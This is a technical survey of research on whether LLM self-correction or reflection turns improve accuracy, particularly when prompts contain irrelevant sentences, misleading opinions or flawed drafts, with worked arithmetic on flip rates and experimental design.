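# Asking a language model to recheck its answer when its context is noisy or misleading

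## What a reflection turn is and how to measure whether it helps

A large language model is a program that receives text and generates a continuation one token (a small piece of text) at a time. The text it receives is its context, which includes the instructions, the question, any documents the user has pasted in and, in a longer conversation, the earlier messages and the model's own answers. A turn is one message and the response to it. In a reflection turn, a user, or a program acting for the user, asks the model to examine its earlier answer and keep or change it. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much this improves accuracy on ordinary questions. Whether it protects accuracy when the context contains misleading material is a separate question that needs a more careful test.

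In an invented example, a user writes: "A bakery sells 12 trays of rolls a day, with 8 rolls on each tray. The café next door sells 5 trays. How many rolls does the bakery sell in a day?" The sentence about the café is irrelevant to the answer. The model responds: "12 + 5 = 17 trays, and 17 × 8 = 136 rolls." The user then sends a request that *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested: "Review your previous answer and determine whether it's correct." The model responds: "The question concerns only the bakery. 12 × 8 = 96, so the answer is 96 rolls."

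The second attempt succeeded here, but it could have failed because the café sentence was still in the context, along with a wrong sum. If the first answer had been 96, the same request might have led the model to change it to 136. According to *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), revision has two separable parts, detecting an error and producing a better answer. A model that can solve the bakery problem may still miss an error in an existing solution, or may see an error in a correct one.

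Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. This is still single-pass reasoning if the model has no later turn in which to revise. To generate each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software picks one, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, asking the same question five times can produce five different solutions.

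### Where the method came from

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is one of the best-known early versions of the idea. A model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and then uses the feedback to rewrite it, for at most four rounds. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. The large gains came on tasks such as dialogue writing, where people or GPT-4 chose the output they preferred. On grade-school mathematics, the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points. In 94% of instances, ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was that everything looked good, so the feedback seldom gave the model anything to revise.

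*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, applied written reflection to repeated attempts at a task. After a failed attempt the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with up to three such notes in its context. The method raised results by 20% on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. But between attempts, a program compared the answer with the known solution and reported whether it was right. This is external feedback, meaning information the model did not have when it first answered. A loop that ends as soon as the answer matches the solution (oracle stopping) uses the right answer to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for revision that uses only the model's own judgement.

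A model can also check its work before it finishes an answer. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought, often with checks and restarts, so a model may abandon a faulty step partway through its only response. In a reflection turn, by contrast, the context already contains a finished answer and a request that may hint at a mistake. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 models with public weights, including reasoning models. For the reasoning models, the experiment measured what one more explicit revision adds to the deliberation they had already done.

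### Sorting interference by content and by arrival

Interference is anything in the context that can lead the model to a wrong answer. It may be irrelevant text, a false statement, a wrong answer from someone else, an unfounded challenge ("are you sure?") or a faulty draft. Planted instructions differ from these because they try to change the task.

The timing of the interference matters as much. The café sentence came before the first answer, so it could lower that answer's accuracy and also affect the recheck. A wrong answer from another agent often comes after the model has first answered, so it can only harm the revision. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) used this order in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, where a model answered alone, saw six simulated peers' answers, and answered again. Faulty drafts fall between the two cases because the first answer is itself the interference for the second.

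Extra text does not always lower a model's accuracy. In *MT-OSC* (2026), one or two added turns that diverted a conversation lowered performance by about 7.88% across six models. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated code files of up to roughly 32,000 tokens before programming problems and found no loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems without the files and 63.2% with the longest set. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that length alone is a poor measure of how misleading a context is. Researchers therefore need to show that the added text lowers accuracy before they can credit any method with protecting against it.

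### The arithmetic of one reflection turn

Let *a* be the share of questions the model answers correctly at first. Let *h* be the harmful revision rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and *b* the beneficial revision rate, the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. After one reflection turn the correct answers come from two groups, those that were right and stayed right and those that were wrong and became right:

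accuracy after one reflection turn = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*b*

Subtracting *a* gives the change in accuracy, (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*, so the turn helps only if *b*/*h* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived the same identity in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, where they call 1 − *h* the "Confidence Level" and *b* the "Critique Score".

Suppose *a* = 0.80, *h* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.15. Of 1,000 questions, the model first answers 800 correctly and 200 wrongly. In the reflection turn, it changes 40 of the correct answers (5%) to wrong ones and corrects 30 of the wrong answers (15%). Accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.79, even though the model corrects wrong answers at three times the rate at which it makes correct ones wrong. At this initial accuracy, the ratio *b*/*h* must exceed 4 for the turn to improve accuracy. That threshold rises quickly with initial accuracy, from 1 at 50%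 to 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

Measured cases show the same pattern. The ratios below follow from the counts and rates that Zhang and Yang and colleagues published. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems.

| Model and benchmark | *a* | *h* | *b* | *b*/*h* | Ratio needed | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 | Zhang |
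| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 14.6 | 6.1 | +1.7 | Zhang |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 | Zhang |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 7.5 | 14.6 | −1.5 | Yang and colleagues |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the rate, but still gained 25.5 points because so few of its first answers were right. That low starting score is somewhat suspicious, since Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% on GSM8K for the older Llama3-8B-Instruct. Part of the gain probably reflects how Zhang's procedure elicited the first answer. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this problem on a task where the model must write text covering a list of given concepts. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, single-pass performance reached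 81.8 and self-correction lowered it to 75.1. The first prompt should therefore contain any task information that the recheck request contains.

Starting accuracy also affects the result within a single benchmark. On the materials-science questions of *MatSciBench* (2025), self-correction lowered the accuracy of five models without built-in reasoning by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. Models get more of the easy questions right at first, so self-correction has more correct answers to spoil and fewer errors to fix.

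The identity is exact for the questions on which someone measured the rates, but it does not predict the result elsewhere, because *h* and *b* depend on the model, the questions and the wording of the request. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that a prompt urging criticism raised the average beneficial rate over three benchmarks from 29.3% to 48.7%, and the harmful rate from 9.1% to 32.2%. The questions a model gets wrong are likely to be harder ones, as Qu and colleagues point out, and a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to repair, which would lower *b*.

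Readers also need to check what each flip rate is a percentage of. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports wrong-to-correct and correct-to-wrong flips as shares of all answers. In the worked example, those shares would be 3% and 4%, and subtracting one from the other shows that accuracy fell by one percentage point. The conditional rates for the same data look far more favourable, with 15% of wrong answers corrected and only 5% of correct answers made wrong.

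### Four conditions and a rival

A before-and-after comparison in a misleading context cannot separate protection against interference from a general benefit of answering twice. A fair test needs four conditions: a clean context without the reflection turn, a clean context with it, an interfered context without it, and an interfered context with it. The questions, the model and the first prompt stay the same throughout, apart from the interference. Call the accuracies C₀ and C₁ in the clean context, without and with the turn, and I₀ and I₁ in the interfered one. The loss to interference is C₀ − I₀, and the part of it that the turn wins back is

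recovered share = (I₁ − I₀) / (C₀ − I₀)

If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60 under interference and the turn raises it to 0.70, the recovered share is one half. A negative value means the turn lowered accuracy further. The formula is unreliable when there was hardly any loss to recover, as with the unrelated code files, because the denominator is close to zero.

The formula does not include C₁, but interpreting its result requires it. If the turn also raises accuracy in the clean context from 0.80 to 0.90, it adds ten points with or without interference, and the gap between the two contexts does not change. The turn is then useful, but there is no evidence that it counteracts the interference in particular. If C₁ stays at 0.80, the ten-point gain is specific to the interfered context. Studies should therefore report the difference between the two gains, (I₁ − I₀) − (C₁ − C₀), alongside the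 recovered share.

When interference arrives after the first answer, that answer can't show the loss in accuracy, so I₀ must be the accuracy of the answer the model gives after seeing the interference, and I₁ the accuracy after a further request to reconsider. Qu and colleagues could make this comparison because they added their reflection step after the model had already responded to its peers. If the response to the peers were counted as the reflection turn, the harm from the interference couldn't be separated from the effect of reflection.

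A reflection turn should also be compared with other uses of the same computation. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, a round of self-correction took three calls to the model: one for the answer, one for the feedback and one for the revision. Three calls could instead produce three independent answers for a majority vote, which takes the most common one. On GSM8K, voting over three answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5% without any reflection. A reflection turn is a poor use of computation if it improves on a single answer but does worse than a vote over three.

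There is more than one way to equalize computation when comparing independent solutions with successive refinement. Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, and found that independent solutions with a majority vote beat successive refinement. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, matched token budgets instead and found the reverse in 43 of 45 comparisons. Neither result is conclusive. In the code experiments of Gu and colleagues, models wrote much shorter reasoning when given an earlier solution, so equal numbers of solutions can mean more computation for the independent ones. Sharma and Chopra capped each attempt at 4,096 tokens. On hard problems, that cap may cut an independent attempt short, while a successive attempt can continue from where the last one stopped. The advantage of successive attempts may then come more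 from continued work than from correcting mistakes.

Even if reflection beat voting, that would not show that the criticism caused the improvement. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) had ChatGPT combine four of its own candidate answers, with or without written criticism of each. The criticism raised an automatic quality score from 60.7 to 72.8 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 80.8% to 76.2%. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that "Please re-answer." worked better on AIME than asking the model to look for problems.

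Voting removes errors that vary from sample to sample, but a misleading sentence can produce the same error in most samples. If four out of five answers include the café's five trays in the sum, the vote returns 136. The comparison therefore has to draw its votes from the interfered context too, where a reflection turn has its best chance of beating voting.

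## Rechecking an answer when nothing in the context is misleading

In a clean context, adding a reflection turn makes almost no difference or slightly hurts performance on many of the reasoning tasks that researchers have tried. Some studies report clear gains, and much of the disagreement is due to differences in how the researchers obtained the first answer.

### Oracle stopping and the 2023 result

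Huang and colleagues wanted to know why earlier experiments had found such large gains from self-correction. They reused most of the earlier prompts and ran up to two rounds of feedback and revision, both with oracle stopping, as in the earlier experiments, and without it. The benchmarks included CommonSenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered the full test sets, while GPT-4 answered a sample of 200 questions from each, except for HotpotQA, where the sample was 100.

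| Model and benchmark | One answer | With oracle stopping | No oracle, one round | No oracle, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

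Every score rose with oracle stopping, and none rose without it. The identity for one reflection turn shows why. Under oracle stopping, a program ends the loop at every correct answer. This forces the harmful revision rate *h* to zero and leaves *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*, which can't be lower than *a*. The measured score can therefore only rise or stay the same, however poor the model's judgement is.

On a multiple-choice test, even random guessing raises accuracy under oracle stopping, where rechecking ends once the answer is correct. With five options, a program that picks at random from the untried options after each wrong answer would correct a quarter of the original errors in the first round and another quarter in the second. Two rounds of guessing would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers. GPT-4 would have reached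 91% by guessing but reached only 85.5% by reviewing.

Without the oracle, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 38.1%, which means it changed at least half of its correct answers to wrong ones in a single round. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. On GSM8K, which has no answer options, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time over two rounds, and its changes were more often harmful than beneficial. They conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

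### A second look by people and by models

The 2023 experiments had no baseline for what a good recheck would achieve. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* provides one by giving people and models the same two-step task. They first answer a question. They then see the question again with an earlier answer, either their own or someone else's, and keep or change that answer. They get no other new information.

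The main test with a single right answer was MalAlgoQA, which has 709 items. Each item gives a mathematics question and someone's answer to it, which may be wrong, and the task is to choose which of four explanations best fits that answer. A second task was to read a film review, from a set of 908, and estimate the writer's rating on a scale of 1 to 10. A third, TISER, has 250 questions about the order of events. The human participants were non-expert crowdworkers in India, about 10 to 15 per dataset.

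On MalAlgoQA, people's average score rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while the models' scores hardly changed. The table also compares ten runs in which the model revised its answer with ten in which it answered again without seeing its earlier answer. The last column comes from another experiment, in which the model was told its answer was wrong.

| MalAlgoQA | First answer | After revision | Fresh answers, ten runs | Revised answers, ten runs | Errors fixed when told |
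|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 75.0% | 74.3% | 73.8% | 74.2% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6% | 77.5% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 33.4% |
| Claude-3.5 | 82.9% | 81.5% | 82.9% | 80.9% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 41.3% |
| Average person | 83.0% | 88.0% | | | |

Over ten runs, GPT-4o's loss shrinks from 1.4 points (about ten questions) to 0.2 points, and DeepSeek-R1's small gain becomes a small loss. Only Claude-3.5 showed a significant difference between revising and answering afresh on this task, and revising was worse. Two newer models showed the same pattern over five runs, with GPT-5-mini falling from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

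Rechecking made all five models' film ratings less accurate on average. Claude-3.5's mean squared error rose from 1.59 to 2.06, while the average person's fell from 2.43 to 2.00. The wording of the request explains part of the models' decline. It presented the earlier answer as "another annotator's", even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. When the researchers instead asked for a change only if the model could identify a specific error, the models revised far less often, and rechecking still increased their error but by a smaller amount.

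Some of the human gain may come from seeing a colleague's answer, which is new information. In the figures for agreement between annotators, the second pass includes revisions of other people's answers as well as people's own, and the accuracy figures may do the same.

### The measure of information gain

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* expresses these results as an information gain, measured in bits. The formal definition is the mutual information between the correct answer and the revised one, given the question and the previous answer. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it can't be negative. The quantity that the researchers actually estimate can be. For a question with a fixed set of options, they run the model ten times before and after revision and compute

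gain = log₂(share of runs correct after revision) − log₂(share of runs correct before revision)

If eight of ten first answers are correct but only seven of ten revised answers are, the gain is log₂(0.7/0.8), or about −0.19 bits. For the film ratings, the gain is ½ log₂(old squared error / new squared error), which is about −0.18 bits for Claude-3.5.

The researchers state that this measure only restates the change in accuracy or squared error and is not independent evidence. It is useful because it puts the two kinds of task on a single scale. The five models scored near zero or slightly below it on MalAlgoQA, and clearly below zero on the film ratings. Across as many as five passes on MalAlgoQA, nearly all of any gain came in the first revision.

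In the paper's results for TISER, Claude-3.5 scored 54.8% after revision and 53.0% with fresh answers, a difference with a *p*-value of about 0.002. This is an exception to the paper's claim that revision never beat a fresh answer by a statistically significant margin. However, the difference is only four or five questions out of 250, and repeated runs on the same questions are weak evidence of how the model would do on others.

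### Whether revision needs new information

The proposed explanation is that a model's earlier answer contains no new information about the correct one, so revising it can't reduce uncertainty and amounts to generating the answer again. This fits the MalAlgoQA averages well but is too strong as a general rule. When a model gets a reasoning problem wrong, the question usually contains enough information to determine the answer, and the model has failed to work it out. Rechecking can then help without new information, just as a person who adds up a column of figures wrongly can find the mistake by adding it up again.

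Majority voting is a clear counterexample because it uses only the model's own answers. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, a vote over nine answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 88.2%. A debate among copies of the model, which also used nine responses, reached 83.0%. The crowdworkers also had no outside information, so they are another counterexample if their gain holds for people revising their own work.

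A more useful question is whether the model used all it knew the first time. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, tested this on CommonSenseQA by varying whether GPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning. The model scored 75.35% when it first answered without written steps. Rechecking raised the score to 75.92% when the model gave its reasons before its verdict, and lowered it to 74.77% when the verdict came first. Each difference is only about seven questions out of 1,221, but both are in the expected direction, since a verdict can't benefit from reasons the model hasn't written yet.

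In the same experiment, GPT-3.5 also scored 75.92% when the first request asked for written steps and no recheck followed. The extra turns therefore gave no higher accuracy than a better first request did in one call.

This matters for *Reflection or Re-Generation?* because its second-pass requests told the models to give the chosen answer first and then a comment of one or two sentences. A model without built-in reasoning therefore had to answer before it could write out any checking. The experiment shows that a quick second answer adds nothing, but it is weaker evidence about a recheck in which the model works through the problem again. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it responds, did not improve either, but it had presumably worked through the problem in its first pass and had few errors left to correct.

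### Detecting an error and correcting it

To separate detecting errors from correcting them, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* first compares how often models changed wrong answers and correct ones. On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones. On the film ratings, the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6. The paper concludes that the models can detect their errors on MalAlgoQA but hardly on the film ratings.

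The MalAlgoQA ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because answering again at random produces the same pattern. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 800 questions correctly and a 20% chance on each of another 200. On average, its first attempt gives 800 correct answers in total. If it answers every question again with no memory of that attempt, 70 of the 800 correct answers become wrong and 70 of the 200 wrong answers become correct. Accuracy is still 80%, but the rate of change is at least four times as high for wrong answers as for correct ones, even though the model detected no errors.

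When a model simply answers again under the same conditions, as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, on average, so *ah* = (1 − *a*)*b* and *b*/*h* = *a*/(1 − *a*). Resampling alone therefore produces the break-even ratio for a reflection turn. At the first-pass accuracies of the five models on MalAlgoQA, this ratio runs from 3 to about 18, close to the range the researchers observed. To show that the models detected their errors, the researchers would have to show that the models changed wrong answers more selectively than fresh sampling does.

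In the second, more informative experiment, the researchers told each model whether its answer was correct, without revealing the right option. All five models were more accurate than with ordinary revision, by 7.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1. Much of the gain came from the models keeping their correct answers, which they did 97% to 99.9% of the time.

Correction was much less reliable. With four options, a model that is told its answer is wrong can fix a third of its errors by guessing among the other three. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude-3.5 did somewhat better than this, GPT-4o matched it, and Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-405B fixed only about a sixth. Telling a model that its answer is wrong is already external feedback, and guided refinement adds more specific help with the revision.

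### Studies that found gains

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest favourable evidence. It used the CorrectBench benchmark to compare eleven correction methods on mathematics, general knowledge, science and programming, with about 100 questions sampled from each of seven datasets. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.46% to 91.74% on GSM8K and from 75.12% to 81.77% on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems.

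Asking the model to reason step by step in a single response gave 91.96% on GSM8K, slightly more than Self-Refine. In the example prompts, Self-Refine's first draft came after nine worked examples with solutions written as Python programs, while the baseline had no examples. Self-Refine's gain over the baseline therefore combines the effects of the examples, writing a program and revision. On MATH, step-by-step reasoning scored 72.59%, below the baseline, so it can't account for Self-Refine's improvement there, but the worked examples might.

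RCI, the method in CorrectBench closest to a plain reflection turn, asks the model to "review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", then to improve the answer. It gained 5.9 points on AQUA, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, and lost 5.3 on the programming problems of HumanEval. On average, it lost about 0.3 points over the seven datasets, which agrees well with the less favourable studies.

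Some of the other methods had outside help. Several used web searches, and an example transcript for Reflexion ends with the message "Answer is CORRECT", which suggests that a program was again checking attempts against the solution. Tie and colleagues did not include majority voting as a baseline, so their results don't show whether using the extra computation to generate independent answers would have helped more.

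The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine more than doubled the average score from 18.56% to 40.69%. The starting score is oddly low, since GPQA questions normally have four options and guessing would give 25%. Qwen2.5-7B began at 7.5%. The researchers may have posed the questions without the options, or the scoring program may have failed to read some of the baseline answers. In the second case, a later turn could raise the score just by stating the same answer more clearly.

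Difficulty probably contributes too, and figures from CorrectBench show how. Tie and colleagues measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected wrong answers and how often it made correct ones wrong when using Chain-of-Verification. In this method, the model writes questions about its draft, answers them separately and then revises. Combining these rates with the model's baseline accuracy gives only a rough estimate of the net effect, because the answers it revised may have come from other models.

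| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Baseline accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Estimated change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 |
| AQUA | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 |

The model was best at correcting errors on HotpotQA and worst on GPQA, but nearly all of the estimated gain came from GPQA, where two thirds of its first answers were wrong. Studies that use hard questions, or that start from poor first answers, are therefore more likely to report that self-correction works.

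### Neutral requests and temperature zero

Liu and colleagues attribute the negative results to wording and randomness. They argue that asking a model to "find problems" implies that there are problems. They compared that request with a more neutral one that asked the model to verify whether the response "provides the most appropriate answer to the question" and then to answer again. They tested four models on six benchmarks at temperature zero.

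The wording of the request made a large difference. The "find problems" request lowered GPT-4 Turbo's average score across the benchmarks from 89.1% to 80.5% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 73.8% to 62.1%. From the same starting averages, the neutral request raised GPT-4 Turbo to 89.7% and Llama-3.1-8B to 74.8%. It raised the averages of all four models, by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

The neutral request did better than the "find problems" request mainly because it led the model to leave most of its answers alone. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 first answered 927 questions correctly and 294 wrongly. After the "find problems" request, it spoiled 149 of the correct answers (16.1%) and corrected 32 of the wrong ones (10.9%). After the neutral request, it spoiled 11 (1.2%) and corrected 12 (4.1%), for a net gain of one question. The neutral request therefore avoided a loss of nearly ten percentage points in accuracy,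 but it corrected few answers for the two further calls to the model that it required.

The gains were also uneven. GPT-3.5 rose from 31% to 47% on HotpotQA but by less than half a point on GSM8K, where the "find problems" request did slightly better. In an additional test on GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 rose from 74.5% to 88.6%, but its first answers had scored more than ten points below the 3-billion version's 85.2%. A larger model from the same family would not normally be so much worse at school mathematics, so its first answers probably did not reflect its full ability.

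The case for temperature zero is more theoretical. If a model assigns the verdict "correct" a probability of 0.6, it will give the other verdict 40% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature zero. Reducing randomness therefore reduces accidental changes, but this helps only when the more probable verdict is right. Otherwise, the model will give the wrong verdict every time.

The evidence is mixed here as well. On CommonSenseQA, a neutral recheck raised GPT-3.5's score by 0.1 points at temperature zero but lowered it by 1.9 points at temperature 1. GPT-4 Turbo gained 3.5 points at temperature zero, from 81.0% to 84.5% on 200 questions. At temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2, its first answers already scored between 84.5% and 86.5%, and rechecking changed the score by at most half a point. The recheck at temperature zero therefore seems to have made up for an unusually weak set of first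 answers.

These two conditions are not always enough. Huang and colleagues also used temperature zero for Llama-2 and GPT-4 Turbo, with the fairly neutral request "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation". After one round of rechecking, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.0%, but Llama-2's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 64.0% to 24.0%. Liu and colleagues would object that the word "correct" still carries a hint. If so, few requests that people actually make would count as neutral.

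Experiments on interference must therefore measure C₁ with the same request and at the same temperature as I₁, since a change of wording alone can move C₁ by ten points.

### Whether stronger models are worse at correcting themselves

In the oracle experiments of Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its errors on CommonSenseQA, while GPT-4 corrected only 19%. A stronger model may correct a smaller share of its errors because those errors are harder, or because it is worse at revision.

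In this case, a third explanation is that GPT-3.5's high correction rate may reflect a willingness to switch answers. It changed its answers far more readily than GPT-4, and oracle stopping kept the changes that happened to succeed while protecting every answer that was already correct. Without the oracle, the same readiness to switch halved GPT-3.5's accuracy. On GSM8K, where a random switch seldom finds the right number, GPT-4 corrected a larger share of its errors than GPT-3.5 did (44% against 35%), although it had only nine errors to correct.

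On MalAlgoQA, models with higher first-pass accuracy generally fixed a larger share of their errors when told about them, from about 17% for the two weakest models to 41% for DeepSeek-R1. If a strong model's remaining errors were always too hard for it to fix, we would expect the opposite. But the result isn't conclusive, because each model was revising a different set of questions. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that every model first answered wrongly, without oracle stopping, and would report how many correct answers each model changed to wrong ones during revision.

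## Distracting sentences, false equations and flawed examples in the prompt

When the prompt contains misleading material from the start, the model has no earlier, unaffected answer to return to. Few experiments on such prompts include a reflection turn. Most of them test instructions, majority votes or changes to the prompt, and their results are a baseline that a reflection turn would have to improve on.

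### Irrelevant sentences

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 problems from GSM8K. They varied the sentence to build GSM-IC, a test of 58,052 problems, and ran most of their experiments on a sample of 4,000.

In one problem, Maria pays $8 for a bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much a year's supply costs. She needs six bars, so the answer is $48. An irrelevant sentence was then added, saying that Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. Codex, an early OpenAI model, had solved the original problem but gave a different wrong answer to the new version under each of three prompting methods. With ordinary written steps, it counted one bar per month and answered $96. When it first broke the problem into smaller questions, it answered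 $960, the only one of the three errors that used the neighbour's 10 months. When it wrote a Python program, it counted 24 bars and answered $192.

With written steps, Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with an added irrelevant sentence. It solved only 6 of the 100 problems with every version of the sentence that the researchers tried. Accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was about something else and 63.1% when it was on the same topic as the problem. The size of the irrelevant number had less effect than the topic.

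Shi and colleagues tried two remedies that don't ask the model to recheck its answer. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, a recovered share of 0.24. Taking a majority vote over 20 answers raised it to 88.1%, a recovered share of 0.69. On the original problems, the vote raised accuracy by only one point, from 95.0% to 96.0%, so almost all of its benefit was specific to the interfered context. This difference is partly a ceiling effect, because the researchers had chosen problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, which left little room to improve on 95%.

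At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so the irrelevant sentence seldom made a problem unsolvable for Codex. It made errors more frequent, but they varied, as they did with the soap, so voting removed many of them. Generating 20 answers takes far more compute than one reflection turn, so this is not an equal-compute comparison. Still, anyone who claims that reflection protects against irrelevant sentences has to address the possibility that a few fresh attempts would work as well.

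GSM-IC adds only one distracting sentence to each problem. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test that controls the number of distractors and the length of the solution separately. A program draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It picks out the path that leads to the answer and attaches quantities that the answer doesn't depend on. It then turns the whole graph into sentences and shuffles them.

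One of the resulting problems asks how many meat markets the Arts Campus has. The campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion market than that, and the campus has four times as many meat markets as the park has Zion markets. The answer is 4 × 4 = 16, which the program records as 1 because it keeps only the remainder after division by 5. The problem also includes two distractors. One gives the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, and the other gives the number of seafood supermarkets as a sum, which makes it a good distractor because it refers to three quantities that belong to the solution.

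On problems with five reasoning steps, Grok-3-Beta got every step right in 43% of solutions with one distractor, but only 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. These figures overstate the loss in correct answers because one wrong step fails the whole solution. Yang, Huang and colleagues report that accuracy on the final answer stayed relatively high. Their prompting experiment also started at one distractor, so there is no baseline without distractors for calculating what share of the loss prompting recovered.

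They also fitted a power law in which the error rate grows as the number of distractors, *m*, raised to an exponent. For Grok-3-Beta the exponent was about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones, which they take as evidence that longer reasoning is more vulnerable to distractors. The second exponent is hard to reconcile with the accuracies above. It predicts that the error rate almost quadruples between one distractor and fifteen, but the measured rate rose from 57% to 81%. The finding that more distractors do more damage is well supported, but the exact power law is not.

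To counter distractors, Yang, Huang and colleagues propose checking partial solutions rather than a finished answer. A separate model scores these while the main model is still writing them, and the search continues from the ones that score best. This improved robustness by up to 6.29% on problems outside the range of the training data. Checking early can stop a solution from following an irrelevant quantity for several more steps.

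### Rewriting the context before answering

Another remedy is to remove the irrelevant text before the model answers. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) does this with two calls to the same model. In the first, the model rewrites the prompt to include only the question and the relevant or unbiased material. In the second, it answers from the rewritten prompt alone.

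In one GSM-IC problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has three times as many and then adds 10 more, and Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama-2-70B-chat put the 1,000 books into an equation about candy and answered 328. When it rewrote the problem first, it left out the sentence about Max and correctly answered 25. On GSM-IC problems with a distractor on the same topic, rewriting raised the model's accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve its accuracy, unlike with Codex.

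When the model gives its final answer in a reflection turn, its context still includes the distracting sentence and any wrong draft that the sentence caused. After a rewrite, the context includes neither. Weston and Sukhbaatar describe their aim as refining "the context, not the response". A program can likewise filter a faulty draft before the next attempt.

An experiment with 200 trivia questions shows how much the removal itself matters. Each question included a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." Some opinions favoured a wrong answer, some rejected the right answer and some suggested the right one. The clean condition had no opinions.

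| Llama-2-70B-chat, trivia questions | Accuracy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion in the prompt | 82.0% | |
| Opinion in the prompt | 62.8% | |
| Opinion, with an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% | 0.46 |
| Rewritten prompt added to the original | 74.5% | 0.61 |
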